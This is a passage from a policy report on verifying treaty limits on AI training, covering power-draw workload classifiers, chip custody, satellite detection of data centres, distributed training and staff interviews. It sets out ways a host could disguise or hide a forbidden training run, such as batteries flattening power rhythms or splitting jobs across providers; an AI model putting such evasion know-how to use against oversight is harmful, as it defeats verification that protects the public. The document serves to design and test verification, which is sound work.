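Total energy use leaves out the timing of the power draw, which reveals more. Chips that train a model together compute, exchange their updates and compute again, roughly once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with each step. A chip that answers customers has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Baker and colleagues would therefore credit the host only with chip-hours whose pattern of power use or data traffic matches what the declared work should produce. The verifier could record the expected pattern on similar chips of her own or calculate it from the code.

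In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work from power draw would probably be difficult if a state was trying to cheat, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. Four tests published in 2026 provide some evidence on this.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and the traffic between the chip and its server. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and tested 20 families of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 chip and made 1,610 five-second recordings, including 680 of disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used a similar probe to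 record 23.4 hours of work, also on one H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, placed the meter at the edge of the site in their method, but tested it only on simulated data.

| Test | Training with no attempt to hide it | Training in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
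| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | All of the five-second windows | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows for the best disguise, but 87% of runs within a day |

The first two tests trained a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work, so their results depend on which disguises the verifier has thought of. Rahman and Tajdari checked this by leaving out one family of disguises at a time, and detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. Their readings also come from software that the host controls, so the results hold only if the hardware prevents the host from falsifying the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp had difficulty detecting a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model's weights, when it was mixed with ordinary question-answering. Adding a rule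 that looks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights raised detection to 98% or more.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead trains its detector only on permitted work, in this case question-answering and idling, and flags everything else. The detector caught all 188 short bursts of training that the experimenter had hidden among answers to requests, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The host doesn't have to supply examples of cheating, but it must let the verifier record its permitted work, and a bad recording can ruin the check. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm sounded during almost all idle periods, so the verifier would at least know that something was wrong. But the detector caught none of one kind of hidden training, and gave no warning, when training made up about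 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

Testing the detector on known training exposes some faults of this kind, but it would not have exposed that one, because the detector still flagged plain training. The verifier therefore has to establish what the chips were doing while she made the recording, for example by re-executing that work too.

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour on the example cluster. But a large training run needs thousands of chips working in step, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many neighbouring chips raise one together.

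Kimpson and colleagues looked for this common rhythm in the power use of a whole site. The time per step drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so they adapted a sonar method that tracks a wandering tone through noise. An ordinary meter would be enough if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Of the eight ways of hiding that they simulated, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method much of the time. In small training experiments, runs with this variation needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality.

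A disguise that needs 93% more compute would raise the forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP from 56 million chip-hours to 108 million, but the example host has only 76 million unexplained. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, so they would also use up more of the host's unexplained chip-hours. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 93% figure on a model with 30 million weights, and it may be lower for large models or for a disguise nobody has tried.

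In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the site declared mostly customer services. The example cluster has declared a large training run, and its strong rhythm could make a second run hard to detect. Separate meters for each hall would help, because a training rhythm in a hall declared as serving customers would contradict the declaration. Some legitimate work also has a regular rhythm, including large batches of automated requests, and a chip's own power management can cause one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat a detection as evidence of a training-like schedule rather than proof of training.

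*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and use could become harder to separate as their designs converge, which may make the distinction less useful. A classifier that looks for training would already miss most rollout generation, because that work resembles answering customers.

### Unmetered power, batteries and heat

This check assumes that the chips' electricity passes through the meters. To keep the example's extra 68 GWh off the meters, a host would need a separate supply of about 32 megawatts, day and night, for 90 days, which could come from a second grid connection or on-site generators. Baker and colleagues propose inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Running generators for three months would also take a lot of fuel, and the verifier could check the deliveries. Rack meters make this easier because they measure what the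 rack uses whatever the source, so inspectors would only have to look for cables that bypass them.

Baker and colleagues also suggest taking the readings either at random times or so often that the host could not practically slow its chips before each one.

Batteries hardly affect the total over 90 days, because the host has to recharge them. The verifier can account for the energy they stored by checking their charge at the beginning and end. They are a bigger problem for the pattern, since a battery that charges and discharges with every training step could flatten the load before it reaches the meter. Kimpson and colleagues point out that this would not slow the training, though the equipment would be expensive and wear out. A site may also install it for an innocent reason, because grid operators dislike sudden swings in demand. The verifier can put her meter between the battery and the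 chips, or on the battery itself, whose charging would show the rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, she needs meters closer to the chips.

Heat offers a check on the meters themselves. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to carry away. In a water-cooled hall, the verifier can estimate the power from the flow of water and how much it warms up:

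heat per second = flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing an extra 32 megawatts takes about 760 litres more every second. Pumps and pipes of that size are hard to overlook, and their readings would contradict a power meter that missed a whole supply. An estimate based on cooling water would probably be too rough to catch a difference of a few per cent, especially at a site cooled partly by outside air. Satellites can also detect heat escaping from the buildings, which is most useful for sites the host has not declared.

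## Looking for computing sites the host did not declare

Re-execution, compute accounting and electricity meters work only in buildings the inspectors know about, so they cannot reveal a forbidden run elsewhere, even if the declared site's records match. To look for another site, the inspectors first need an idea of how big it would be.

### The size of a hidden run

Suppose again that the agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP. On H100 chips at 40% utilization, such a run needs:

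10^26 / (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

To finish in 90 days, the host would need about 32,500 chips, which would draw about 45 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the hidden site would draw about 39 megawatts.

A different number format or schedule makes the site much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation maps AI data centres, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch knows, which would halve the number of H100s needed.

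| Hidden run of 10^26 FLOP | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit numbers | 32,500 | 45 MW |
| 90 days, 8-bit numbers | 16,200 | 23 MW |
| One year, 16-bit numbers | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| One year, 8-bit numbers | 4,000 | 6 MW |

A verifier who looked only for 45-megawatt sites would be looking for the easiest ones to find. But she has longer than the training run itself to find a site, because before training starts somebody has to make, ship and pay for the chips, prepare a building and connect the power. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

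### Following the chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. They count fewer than 20 factories that make AI chips, compared with roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched data centres would spend most of their time in ones that don't do AI work, including some that run governments' classified networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plain-language version of their argument, adds that watching only large data centres would encourage cheats to use many small ones.

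Chip custody means knowing where each chip is and who owns it, from manufacture to destruction. Drawing on Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart, a custody check could go as follows:

1. Inspectors at the factory count the finished chips and record an identifier for each that is hard to copy.
2. Every owner declares where its chips are. Owners of a few chips may be exempt.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of the declared chips, and cameras record whether any leave the building.
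4. When a chip dies, the owner keeps it until an inspector has seen it or watched its destruction.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose hosts in one country have registered 2 million chips, and 32,500 of them are not at their registered locations. By the sampling formula, 183 chips picked at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 32,500. If the register listed 10 million chips and the same number were misplaced, it would take about 920.

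Sampling the register cannot find a chip that was never entered in it, so the verifier also has to compare the register with the factory count. She also needs to see dead chips, because a host could report working chips as scrapped and use them at an undeclared site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 17,500 failures a year. Many of these would not destroy a chip, but a verifier who took the host's word for which chips were scrapped could lose track of thousands.

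Chips sold before the counting began are the hardest to trace. Baker and colleagues think the verifier could still find out where many of them are and who owns them. She would have to be thorough, though, because the hidden run uses only 32,500 chips. That is about 2% of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia would ship in 2024, according to an estimate they cite.

The nearest thing to chip custody today is American export control, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China and other countries, but smugglers get around it. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations and let them stay anonymous, as Rahman notes. The bill is evidence that senators take the problem seriously, but a verifier would also need to know whether the share of chips that gets through is nearer 0.2% or 20%, which the bill doesn't show. Treaty custody could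 be tighter than export control if the destination country let inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

A chip could also help prove its location. Servers at known places send it a challenge, and it signs the reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent must come from within 150 kilometres. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect it from a state. Rahman points out that existing chips lack this feature and that it cannot be added to many of them. If most chips had it, a large group that suddenly stopped replying would be a warning sign.

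### Suppliers, power companies and payments

A hidden site also needs cooling machinery, generators, transformers and network equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest collecting documents from suppliers of this equipment. Customs records can show more chips entering a region than its declared sites could use, but they miss chips made and used in the same country.

A power company's records cover all its customers, and a new 45-megawatt connection would stand out in most such records. Factories and ordinary data centres use as much power as an AI site, so the verifier would still have to find out what each large customer was using it for. If a state refused to share its grid data, Wasil and colleagues expect that other states would try to obtain it by espionage. They think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The one-year, 8-bit version of the hidden run, at 6 megawatts,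 would probably go unnoticed.

The cost is harder to keep small. At Rahman's prices, an H100 with its share of the server and network costs about $50,000, so 32,500 of them would cost $1.6 billion. Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for a complete site gives $1.4 billion for 45 megawatts. Even 4,000 chips would cost about $200 million.

Banks already report suspicious payments to the authorities, and Wasil and colleagues propose that they also flag large purchases of AI hardware. In the early 2010s, a single bank report in the United States led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Auditors could also check a company's spending for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues warn that a company can forge the documents, though staff who know about the forgery might expose it.

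Rahman considers purchases on this scale easy to detect when private firms make them in a market economy. They are harder to detect when a government pays its own chipmaker from a secret budget, because neither the bank nor the seller has any reason to report the payment. Financial evidence is therefore strongest against a company hiding a training run from its own government, and weakest against a government hiding one from its treaty partners. It also shows how much was spent but not where the computing site is.

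### Looking from above

Satellite images can supply the address. Epoch AI has run the most useful public test of this, by mapping large AI data centres from commercial images, building permits, news and company statements. Its analysts look for three things that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse:

- cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans, on the roof or around the building
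- rows of backup generators
- an electrical substation nearby

In one case, researchers learned from a newspaper report that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. One building at a Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and they calculated that these provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow given in a permit corresponds to almost exactly the same amount. The analysts knew the true value in only two cases, and their estimates were nearly right in both. Where they had some other reference, such as a figure based on the number of chips, their estimates were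 between 77% and 118% of it. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI expects an estimate of the computing equipment's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Mistakes can be much larger when the analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

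By 3 December 2026 the map covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This share is not a detection rate. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is in places it never tried to map. But it also had help that a verifier looking for a hidden site would not get, because companies announced many of these projects and local governments published the permits.

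The map is least reliable for the kinds of site that could hold a hidden run. Epoch AI says it can miss data centres below 100 megawatts, and the largest hidden site in the table is less than half that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, though this design should become less practical as chips get hotter.

A treaty verifier could do better than a research group because it would have government satellites and more analysts. Infrared images could show that a supposedly empty building is giving off heat. Wasil and colleagues propose that states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and Russia did in nuclear arms control. The verifier would also need a written procedure for reading the images, so that the host's analysts could repeat its work. The Federation of American Scientists'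 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain how to read the images.

Extreme concealment has its own risks. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss. Few companies know how to build one, so the host would have to trust one of those companies to keep quiet.

### Hidden rooms and suspect sites

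The undeclared chips might also be next door to the declared ones. Suppose the example cluster of 100,000 chips, which draws about 140 megawatts, shares its site with a hidden hall that draws 45 megawatts. The total would be 1.32 times what the host declared. That is within the error Epoch AI expects of its estimates, so an image could not settle whether the site held undeclared chips.

Nuclear inspectors check for hidden rooms and pipes by comparing a plant's plans with the building, partly while it is under construction. Baker and colleagues propose doing the same for data centres. An inspector could walk the floor plan and add up the cooling and electrical capacity to see whether it exceeds what the declared halls need. Much of this is easier before the walls are closed and the machines are running. Spare capacity proves little by itself, since owners often build for later expansion, but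 it can help the inspector decide where to search.

To check a building that the host has not declared, the verifier needs the right to visit on suspicion. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 short-notice inspections a year that the United States and Russia made at each other's nuclear facilities. But those inspectors went to sites on agreed lists, so the precedent is weaker for a building whose purpose is in dispute.

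Random selection works less well for finding hidden sites than for checking chips. If the hidden site were one of the 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, 18 randomly chosen visits would have a 3.6% chance of finding it, so the verifier has to use images, power records, purchases and tips to decide where to go. Inspectors can then do a fairly simple check, looking for AI chips and comparing their identifiers with the register. An unregistered chip breaks the custody rules whatever it was computing, so inspectors don't need to see the host's code or data.

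States will still argue about the number of visits. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors could spy. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. With better evidence from outside, the parties would need fewer visits, because each visit would be more likely to go to the right place.

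### Computing rented from others

A host could rent all of the chips. At the price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 70 million chip-hours would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the cost of building the site. The run would require no new building or unusual hardware purchase, and it might take place in a country with no connection to the host.

The best source of evidence is then the cloud provider, which knows that a customer is using thousands of chips for months and has a payment record. Outsiders often don't know this, because the arrangement between an AI company and a data centre's owner is often secret, according to Epoch AI. If the provider's country has joined the agreement, the provider has to account for its chip-hours like any other host, and the account should name the customer behind each large job.

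The customer could divide the work so that no single job looks large. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank payments to avoid reports. They based a detection method on what a cloud provider could realistically observe, and it detected structuring efficiently in the scenarios they analysed. But one provider sees only its own customers. Daley treats a run spread over several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, because the verifier may know about all the chips but still have to connect the jobs and work out who ordered them. The verifier would have to collect reports from many providers and add up the computing hours of customers with the same owners or source of money.

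Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could help assign blame by requiring providers and their governments to report violations, which they will usually be in a position to notice before an international inspector does. A report would then point to the customer, and a failure to report would suggest that the provider was involved. The requirement would not cover providers in countries outside the agreement, so they would also use export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips concentrated in cooperative states.

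### Training spread over many small sites

Most of these methods rely on the site being large. A host that could train a large model across hundreds of small sites would have no 45-megawatt building to photograph and no single power connection to investigate. This is the most serious objection to searching for hidden data centres, and progress in distributed training has strengthened it.

Ordinary training needs fast links between the chips. In low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average the results. The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B (2026), a model with 72.7 billion weights that participants trained together over the internet. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one and a half times as much as GPT-3 and one two-hundredth of the 10^26 limit. Its chips spent 94.5% of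 their time computing, and the model matched Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size. In 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov, whom Rahman cites, judged a far larger run feasible, but it would link 23 large data centres with a total power of 10 gigawatts, and a satellite would easily find each centre.

Rahman concludes from a simulation based on such results that a determined developer could exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules using only sites too small to require registration. His main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, which he extends to as many as 250 times more copies. He considers the overall finding robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good data and is willing to train for up to two years. A hidden distributed run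 of 10^26 FLOP is therefore a projection, although one a little larger than Covenant-72B is close to what people have already done.

Custody checks and staff reports can still work when the clusters are small, as Baker and colleagues also argue. Spreading the work wastes computing because the copies drift apart between averages, so the host has to buy extra chips. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much in hardware as one in a single cluster. The cost rises sharply for larger runs and reaches several billion dollars at 10^26. Every extra chip has to come from a factory, which gives inspectors who track chip custody more chances to notice. Each extra site also needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them might talk.

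Rahman rated six countermeasures by judgement rather than by experiment.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Counting memory as well as speed when deciding which clusters to register | Medium | Medium | Low |
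| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

No measure gets a high rating against a state. Rahman recommends the first four together, since each makes the others more effective. The memory rule, for example, would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and inspectors who found one might learn where the others were. Inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, because training with newer methods can continue after a few sites are lost.

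These replies make the exemption for small owners harder to justify. A treaty proposal that Rahman examines would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A host that kept each site at that limit would need about 2,000 sites for 32,500 chips. A higher threshold would spare universities and small firms, but it would also let a host use fewer sites and fewer accomplices. The parties would have to base the threshold on the size of the training run they most want to catch, and lower it as training methods improve.

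Custody would fail altogether if people could train large models on consumer electronics, which nobody registers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would also undermine monitoring of chips inside data centres. The verifier would then have to rely on the people involved, and a network of thousands of machines would probably need many people.

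## Interviewing staff and hearing whistleblowers

People have to build, operate, pay for and conceal a forbidden run, whether the host puts it in one hidden hall or spreads it over hundreds of small sites. Inspectors can talk to these people. Baker and colleagues distinguish whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, from interviewees, who may give it away by accident, for instance by describing a week's work that doesn't match the logs. Regulators already use both methods. How well these methods would work against a determined state depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are.

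### Who would have to know

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would have information about each violation. Applied to the forms of staging, their list looks like this:

| What the host stages | Who would know, besides the officials who ordered it |
|---|---|
| Doctored records of a declared run | Researchers and engineers who worked on the run; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
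| A rehearsed evaluation | Researchers and engineers who worked on the model and would notice false results |
| A showcase run, with a second run in a known data centre | The second run's researchers and engineers; anyone who altered the declared work to hide it; staff who manage the cluster |
| A showcase run, with a second run at an undeclared site | The second run's researchers and engineers; builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips and energy; finance, procurement and legal staff |

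The showcase run requires the fewest false records but probably the most people. A few engineers and a manager might be enough to doctor a log, whereas a hidden 45-megawatt hall needs electricians, guards and accountants. Many of them would not know they were helping to break a treaty. An electrician may know only that he wired a very large hall at a certain address, but that is enough to alert a verifier if the address isn't on the verifier's list of sites.

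Few people have the skills to defeat the technical checks. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. A verifier could identify most of these researchers and give them a way to report suspicious job offers.

The sampling formula also applies to accomplices, if each independently has the same chance of revealing the deception. If that chance is 1%, at least one of 20 accomplices would expose the host 18% of the time. With 287 accomplices, the number of contributors OpenAI named for GPT-4, this rises to 94%. If the chance is 0.1%, the figures drop to 2% and 25%. The accomplices' loyalty matters as much as how many there are, and nobody has measured it for this purpose. The true chances of exposure are probably lower than the formula gives,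 because a host would pick accomplices for their loyalty and watch them afterwards.

Some AI staff do speak out. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of the staff of the leading companies (post quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). But signing a petition is far less dangerous than exposing a secret programme run by one's own government.

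### From the staff list to the interview

Baker and colleagues describe most parts of an interview procedure. The random draw below follows the same reasoning as the sampling of chips and records.

1. The host hands over a list of staff in the relevant roles. The verifier compares it with publications, social media profiles and the usual headcount for such work.
2. She draws interviewees by lot and adds the people whose roles matter most.
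3. Each interviewee comes alone to a building that the verifier has secured, and stays as long as everyone else does.
4. The interviewer asks about the person's own work before showing any documents.
5. The interviewee reads the host's declarations about that work and says whether they are right.
6. The verifier compares the answers with one another and with the logs, commitments and meter readings.

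The host could leave people off the list of staff to interview or send impostors. An interviewer can test whether someone knows what an engineer in that job should know, and colleagues could report that an employee is missing or fake.

Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a camera behind the employee or spyware on her laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the host regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier guards. If they all go and stay equally long, the host can't tell from the visits who talked. People the host watches less closely, such as a supplier's staff, could still use anonymous online channels.

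Employees need a way to read the host's declarations without showing them to the verifier, since the declarations may contain trade secrets that she has no right to see. In one low-tech version, the host loads them onto a single computer for the employee to read. A representative of each side sits in the room, but neither can see the screen. The verifier may take only a hash, which she uses to check whether the employee read the same declarations that the host submitted elsewhere. Reading the declarations lets an employee who knows of no violation still catch a false statement. An engineer who spent March preparing a dataset would notice if the declared training data left it out.

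How many people to interview depends on how often those who know about a hidden run give it away. Suppose 500 people are on the list and 40 of them know. If the verifier interviews 50 at random, she has a 99% chance of meeting at least one of the 40. If each of those who know has only a 20% chance of giving the run away in an interview, her chance of learning about it is about 55%. Interviewing all 500 would raise it above 99%. At half an hour each, that takes 250 hours, or about ten working days with four rooms in use for six hours a day. This is practical at an AI developer but not at its largest suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so there the verifier would have to choose the teams closest to the work.

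### Detecting lies

Interviewers who rely on a person's manner are barely better than chance at telling lies from truth. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined studies with 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

These rates would make a verifier's notes nearly useless. If the 40 accomplices lied and the other 460 people told the truth, she would suspect about 19 of the liars and 179 of the honest people. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

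Interviewers are much better at judging whether a suspect is lying when they hold back evidence at first. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues had 82 police trainees each question one mock suspect, who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. Half of the trainees had learned to ask for a full account, including the points the evidence touched, before revealing the evidence. Liars tend to avoid or deny incriminating details when they don't know what evidence the interviewer has, so their accounts conflicted with the evidence more often. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained ones.

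An AI inspector could use the technique with a meter reading. Suppose the host says that a hall was serving customers in March, but the hall's power use rose and fell in the regular rhythm of a training run. The interviewer asks the cluster operator which jobs ran that month, who had access and what broke. She shows him the reading only when he has finished. An honest operator might already have mentioned something that explains it, such as a batch of automated requests. An operator repeating a cover story is more likely to have said something that rules out that explanation. The host will learn what evidence the interviewer has as soon as the first interviewee goes back to work, so she should hold such interviews close together or keep different evidence for different people.

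The 85% figure probably would not hold in a real inspection. The suspects in the experiment had little at stake, and no employer had used its own copy of the logs to prepare them. Even at 85% accuracy, the verifier in the example would suspect 34 liars and 67 honest people. She could use her suspicions to decide which records to sample next, but they would not prove a violation.

### Coached answers and separated teams

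Coaching works best on questions that people expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed pairs of people about a lunch they had eaten together or only claimed to have eaten. The liars' answers matched well on the predictable questions, but less well when the interviewer asked where things were in the restaurant or had each person draw it. The researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly from how well these less predictable responses matched.

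Engineers who really worked on a training run share many memories of it. An inspector could ask several of them, separately, to sketch where the teams sat, list the worst crashes in order, or say who was on call when a network switch failed. Honest memories also differ, so she would first need to learn how much by asking the same kinds of questions about a period that nobody disputes. Identical wording in many answers may point to a script, though lawyers might also have coached staff at a company with nothing to hide.

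A host can also divide the work so that few people see enough to understand it. Separate teams might prepare the data, write the code and run the machines, each given an innocent explanation. The check on declarations is meant to counter this, because staff need only judge whether a statement about their own work is true. It fails if the few who handle the false statements are all willing to lie, and Baker and colleagues concede that a host might achieve that with a major effort to ensure secrecy and loyalty.

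### Pressure from the state

A government can frighten witnesses more than a company can. When United Nations weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave them the right to interview people in private and to take interviewees and their families abroad. In January 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that they had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad and had been told that each would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested that the people asked might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. By 7 March, the inspectors had asked 38 people, and 10 had accepted the inspectors' terms.

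After the invasion, American-led teams searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The refusals had looked like concealment, but frightened people refuse whether or not there is anything to hide. An AI verifier should read little into one engineer's reluctance, and more into a host's refusal to make staff available at all. The agreement can also require everyone on the list to attend, so that nobody has to volunteer and nobody draws attention by going.

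Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum as well as money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their tips help bring in, and reported awards of about $600 million in 2023. Large rewards encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when the verifier can independently confirm an allegation.

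### Retaliation and leaked secrets

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR in that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job."

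OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. The public statements don't settle who is right. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that the firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak. An inspector who arrived the following week would have faced that fear whichever account was true.

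Hosts worry about espionage in interviews, as they do in site visits, because an inspector could press an employee to describe a valuable training method. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in writing beforehand on what a whistleblower may disclose. Whistleblowers could describe the suspected violation and give enough information to investigate it, but could share digital copies of models, data or code only inside a system that keeps them confidential. The two sides would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask, so that employees can tell the host if an inspector goes further.

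Such a list would help in a dispute like OpenAI's, since both sides could point to the same text. But it would not stop a host from dismissing a troublesome witness on other grounds, so the verifier would also need notice of every departure from the staff list and the right to interview people after they leave.

### Legal protection in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, whistleblower protection for AI staff varies by state and subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It forbids them to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.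 That includes a safety researcher but probably not a cluster operator or an accountant, who would have to rely on more general laws. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in May 2025, was drafted to include contractors and former employees.

European law protects more of the people in the table of accomplices. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and the staff of suppliers. An employer that penalises someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and in November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for these reports.

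Both systems were built to protect people who report to their own authorities, not to treaty inspectors, and the AI Act exempts AI made solely for military, defence or national security purposes. An employee who told a foreign inspector about a classified training run could go to prison in most countries. A treaty would have to oblige each state to make such reports legal, but a state that was violating the treaty would have little reason to honour that obligation.

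### The attestation rule

Even when an employee speaks freely, the host may control what the evaluator can repeat. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research needs either the company's formal attestation or independent proof before it can publish what employees tell it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to an Apollo thread that Mowshowitz quotes.

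Employees misremember, or talk about projects they know only from hearsay, so a company can reasonably ask to confirm a claim before an outsider prints it under the company's name. If the company is honest, the attestation rule filters out such mistakes.

Asking the host to attest to facts learned from staff works badly when the host is the suspect, because the host will not confirm the statements that matter most. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps only while refusals are rare. If a host declined often, citing confidentiality each time, a single refusal would be uninformative. The request could also expose the source if only two or three people could have known the fact. The interviews are also not private in the sense that Baker and colleagues intend. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's formal conversations with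 staff must go on record.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was a misrepresentation, and that assessors had contact with staff and could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

A treaty verifier should not accept the attestation rule, because she doesn't need to publish what an engineer tells her or get the host to agree with it. If the engineer mentions a large job in April that the host never declared, she can ask for April's records without giving a reason, and hide the request among others so that it doesn't identify him as the source.

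### Fewer people in on the secret

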